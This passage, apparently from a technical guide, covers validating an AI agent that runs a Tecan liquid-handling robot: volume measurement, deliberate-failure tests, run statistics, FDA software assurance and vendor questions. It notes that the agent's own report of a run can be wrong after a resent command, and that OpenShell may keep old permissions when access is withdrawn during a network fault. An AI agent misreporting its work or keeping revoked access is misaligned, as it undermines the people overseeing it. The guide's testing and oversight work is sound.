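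The tester should also put errors into correct plans, such as a transfer from C5 instead of C4, to measure how many the checks catch. If 1 per cent of plans contained an error and the checks missed 5 per cent of those, about one plan in 2,000 would reach the robot with an error.

### Measuring volumes by weight or dye

The next stage tests whether the robot delivers the planned volumes. The international standard for this is ISO 23783, *Automated liquid handling systems* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers two kinds of error. Systematic error is the difference between the average delivered volume and the target, and random error is the scatter around that average. Many laboratories call systematic error "accuracy", but ISO uses that word for the two errors combined.

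A technician can measure the dispensed volume by weighing the container before and after the robot adds liquid, then dividing the difference by the liquid's density. Alternatively, the robot can dispense a coloured solution, and a plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs. The dye method is faster for a whole plate because the standard weighing method measures one pipetting channel at a time.

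Weighing is usually better for checking a tight limit. ISO lists a typical systematic error of at most 0.9 per cent for weighing volumes from 20 µL to just under 200 µL. It lists 3 per cent for the simplest dye method, which covers 1 to 100 µL in a 96-well plate, so a laboratory cannot use that method to confirm that its robot is within 1 per cent of the target.

Suppose one channel has a target of 12.5 µL and delivers these ten volumes, in microlitres:

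12.1, 12.3, 12.2, 12.4, 12.2, 12.3, 12.1, 12.2, 12.3, 12.2

The average is 12.23 µL, so the systematic error is:

12.23 − 12.5 = −0.27 µL, or −2.2 per cent of the target

The usual measure of scatter is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the average. The standard deviation here is 0.095 µL:

CV = 0.095 ÷ 12.23 = 0.8 per cent

This channel is consistent but always delivers slightly too little. With a sample at 40 ng/µL and the correct 37.5 µL of diluent, the finished well would be at 9.8 ng/µL, which is fine for this job. If the average had been perfect but the CV had been 15 per cent, some wells would have been far outside the limits.

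ISO requires at least ten deliveries for a calibration but sets no minimum for routine tests. It also recommends checking the individual results for patterns before calculating anything, since an average can hide a steady drop across the plate.

Each laboratory has to choose limits that suit its procedure. *Validation of an automated system for aliquoting of HIV-1 Env-pseudotyped virus stocks* gives an example from a system with Tecan tips. The coefficient of variation measured by weight was 0.47 to 0.48 per cent, against a limit of 0.75 per cent. The monthly dye test gave a result of 1.1 to 1.2 per cent, against a limit of 3 per cent.

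Water is a good first test liquid, but a robot that pipettes water well can still pipette a thick protein solution badly. *Automated Gravimetric Calibration to Optimize the Accuracy and Precision* (Bessemans, Jully and colleagues, 2016) describes how the vaccine maker GSK set up a Tecan Freedom EVO for volumes from 3 to 900 µL. GSK worked out pipetting settings for each solution, including sucrose, a milk protein and the adjuvants that strengthen vaccines.

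These measurements test the robot more than the agent. To test both, the laboratory can fill the source plate with dye at different concentrations and have the agent plan the whole dilution. If the concentrations in neighbouring wells differ at least twofold, a transfer from the wrong neighbour leaves the dye in the final well clearly too strong or too weak. The pattern should not be symmetrical, or it could hide a mix-up between rows and columns.

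### Stopping a run and causing failures

While there is only water or dye on the deck, the laboratory should find out what happens when something fails halfway through a run.

| Deliberate failure | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Press the emergency stop | The arm stops, and the agent cannot restart it |
| Stop OpenShell's supervisor | The agent freezes, and the robot finishes or pauses as the laboratory has decided |
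| Disconnect the AI model | The robot reaches a safe state without further instructions |
| Let the database token expire | The agent reports the problem and does not use old data |
| Disconnect the robot's MCP server after a command | The agent finds out what the robot did before sending anything again |

If the agent sends a command to transfer 12.5 µL and receives no reply, it may treat the command as failed and send it again. If the first transfer was in fact carried out, the well receives 25 µL. A frozen agent could also repeat a transfer when it resumes, so the tester should measure the wells afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

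Staff need a way to stop a run at the robot or in FluentControl, and everyone on the night shift should know how to use it, because changing the policy does not reliably stop a run. In the version of OpenShell that NVIDIA documented in May, the supervisor kept its last working settings if it could not get new ones from the gateway, so an operator who withdrew the agent's access during a network fault could have left the old permissions in force.

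### Control samples

Results can be wrong even when the volumes are correct. *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics* describes a robot that prepared the calibration mixture for measuring ten amino acids in a reference material from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The results agreed with the certified values when the robot removed the caps from the vials, but were biased when it pierced the seals with syringes. An agent could easily treat the two methods as interchangeable.

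For the DNA job, the control plate should contain samples of known concentration and blanks without DNA. It should also contain DNA from several recognisable sources, such as different bacteria, at the same concentration, so that sequencing the finished wells would reveal any swapped samples.

### Supervised runs and rare failures

The first real runs should use samples that the laboratory can replace, and a person should approve every plan, check the deck and stay near the robot. *A scalable, fully automated process* describes a daily dye test of the robot and software that prompts the operator to compare the deck with a picture before each step. Both checks take little enough effort to continue after the supervised stage.

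A few dozen clean runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a test of that length would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The shortcut 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound for tests of more than about 30 runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the shortcut to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4 to 12 per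 cent, depending on the series.

For a laboratory that does 20 runs a day, the figures are:

| Clean runs | Days of testing | Failure rate could be up to | At that rate, one failure on average every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 14% | 9 hours of a 24-hour day |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | day |
| 300 | 15 | 1% | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 150 | 0.1% | 50 days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the clean runs alone cannot show that. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. If the laboratory then changes the system to fix the fault, it should restart its count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

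Few laboratories can spare 150 days for testing, so real runs are not a practical way to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Thousands of simulated jobs can demonstrate a very low rate of planning errors, but not of physical problems such as bubbles or a badly placed plate. Keeping human approval and independent checks is safer for irreplaceable samples, however well the tests go.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble later use. Three hundred dilutions of the same easy plate provide little evidence of how the agent will handle other work. The runs should include the usual range of samples, different users, Monday mornings after the robot has stood idle, and the overnight runs the laboratory wants the agent to do. Failures also tend to come in groups, so 20 runs spoiled by one wrong liquid class are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

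After a successful supervised stage, the laboratory should remove one safeguard at a time. Staff might first stop watching the robot, then require approval only for plans with unusual samples, while still measuring one finished plate in 20. If a spot check fails, the laboratory should return to full supervision until staff find the cause.

### Changes that require a retest

| Change | Tests to repeat |
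|---|---|
| New model version or standing instructions | Simulation, control samples and supervised runs |
| New policy or credential | Access tests |
| New OpenShell version | Access tests and deliberate failures |
| New instrument driver or FluentControl version | Simulation, dye runs, deliberate failures and control samples |
| New liquid, tip or pipetting setting | Volume measurements and control samples |
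| New type of protocol | Every stage, with access tests only if the policy changes |

A small change to a liquid handler's setup can cause large errors. *Automation assisted anaerobic phenotyping for metabolic engineering* reports that a larger air gap in the tips increased the error for every tip, to as much as 40 per cent.

Model updates take more retesting time than any other change. At 20 runs a day, 300 supervised runs take 15 working days, so a laboratory that accepted a new model every month would spend most of its time retesting. Laboratories should stay on one version for as long as they can and update only for a specific reason. They can also repeat a fixed set of simulated jobs every week, in case the provider has changed the model without changing its name.

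Policy changes are easier to detect. According to NVIDIA, the command `openshell policy list` shows a sandbox's policy revision history, so users can compare the current revision with the one that passed the tests.

### The FDA's guidance on software assurance

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) advises medical device makers on how much to test the software they use in production and quality control, including AI tools. This final version, issued in February 2026, replaced one from September 2025. The advice is not legally binding, but companies are legally required to validate the software.

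A company that uses a liquid handler to fill diagnostic test kits might therefore need to follow it or find another way to meet the same requirements. A laboratory doing early drug discovery usually would not have to, but the approach is still useful there.

The company first identifies what each software function is for. It then asks whether a foreseeable failure could cause a quality problem that makes the product unsafe. If so, the function has a "high process risk" and needs more rigorous testing. A foreseeable failure need not be likely, and the FDA gives a power cut as an example.

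Some of the agent's functions can be high risk and others not. The FDA generally considers it high risk for software to adjust a process from automated feedback without a person's awareness or review. A closed loop in which the agent changes the volumes in a test kit after each measurement closely fits that description. The risk may be lower if the agent only drafts the change and a qualified person checks it, provided the check can find errors. The FDA makes the same distinction for software that orders materials, depending on whether a qualified person checks the materials before use.

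For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted tests, in which the tester follows written steps and compares the outcome with an expected result, or a mixture of scripted and unscripted tests. An agent complicates scripted testing because it may write a different but equally good plan each time. The expected result should therefore be a set of conditions, such as 500 ng in every well and no sample in a new position. The tester can run the same case 20 times and record how many plans meet the conditions. Unscripted tests, in which an experienced person tries to confuse the agent, are good for finding cases nobody thought to script.

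The FDA wants the record to include the intended use, the risk assessment, the tests and any problems, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, who did the testing and when, and a signed approval where appropriate. It prefers digital records such as system logs to screenshots. This preference should save laboratories some work.

### Questions to ask Tecan before buying

The FDA also recommends assessing the software's supplier, for example through an audit or a review of its development and security practices. Tecan lists what OpenShell controls, but its December release does not cover stopping a run midway or what the robot does if OpenShell fails. A buyer should ask for written answers to the questions below, and for a demonstration of the first three on a robot with containers of water on its deck.

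1. How does a person stop a run midway, and does stopping the agent also stop the robot?
2. What happens to the robot and the samples if OpenShell, the network or the AI model fails during a run?
3. When the agent resumes, how does it find out which transfers the robot has already made?
4. Which instruments and versions of FluentControl does agentic control support?
5. Does the agent write new scripts or only fill in methods that a specialist has validated?
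6. Must a person approve each plan before the robot moves, and which software enforces this?
7. Which checks on volumes, wells and reagents work independently of the agent?
8. Which AI model does the agent use, where does it run, and can the laboratory stay on one version?
9. Which version of OpenShell does Tecan supply, who writes the policy, and how long will that version receive security fixes?
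10. How many runs has Tecan completed, on which procedures, and how many failed or gave a wrong result?
11. Can the laboratory export the agent's messages and the robot's records together?
12. Can the laboratory run its own tests before paying, and who bears the cost if the agent ruins samples?
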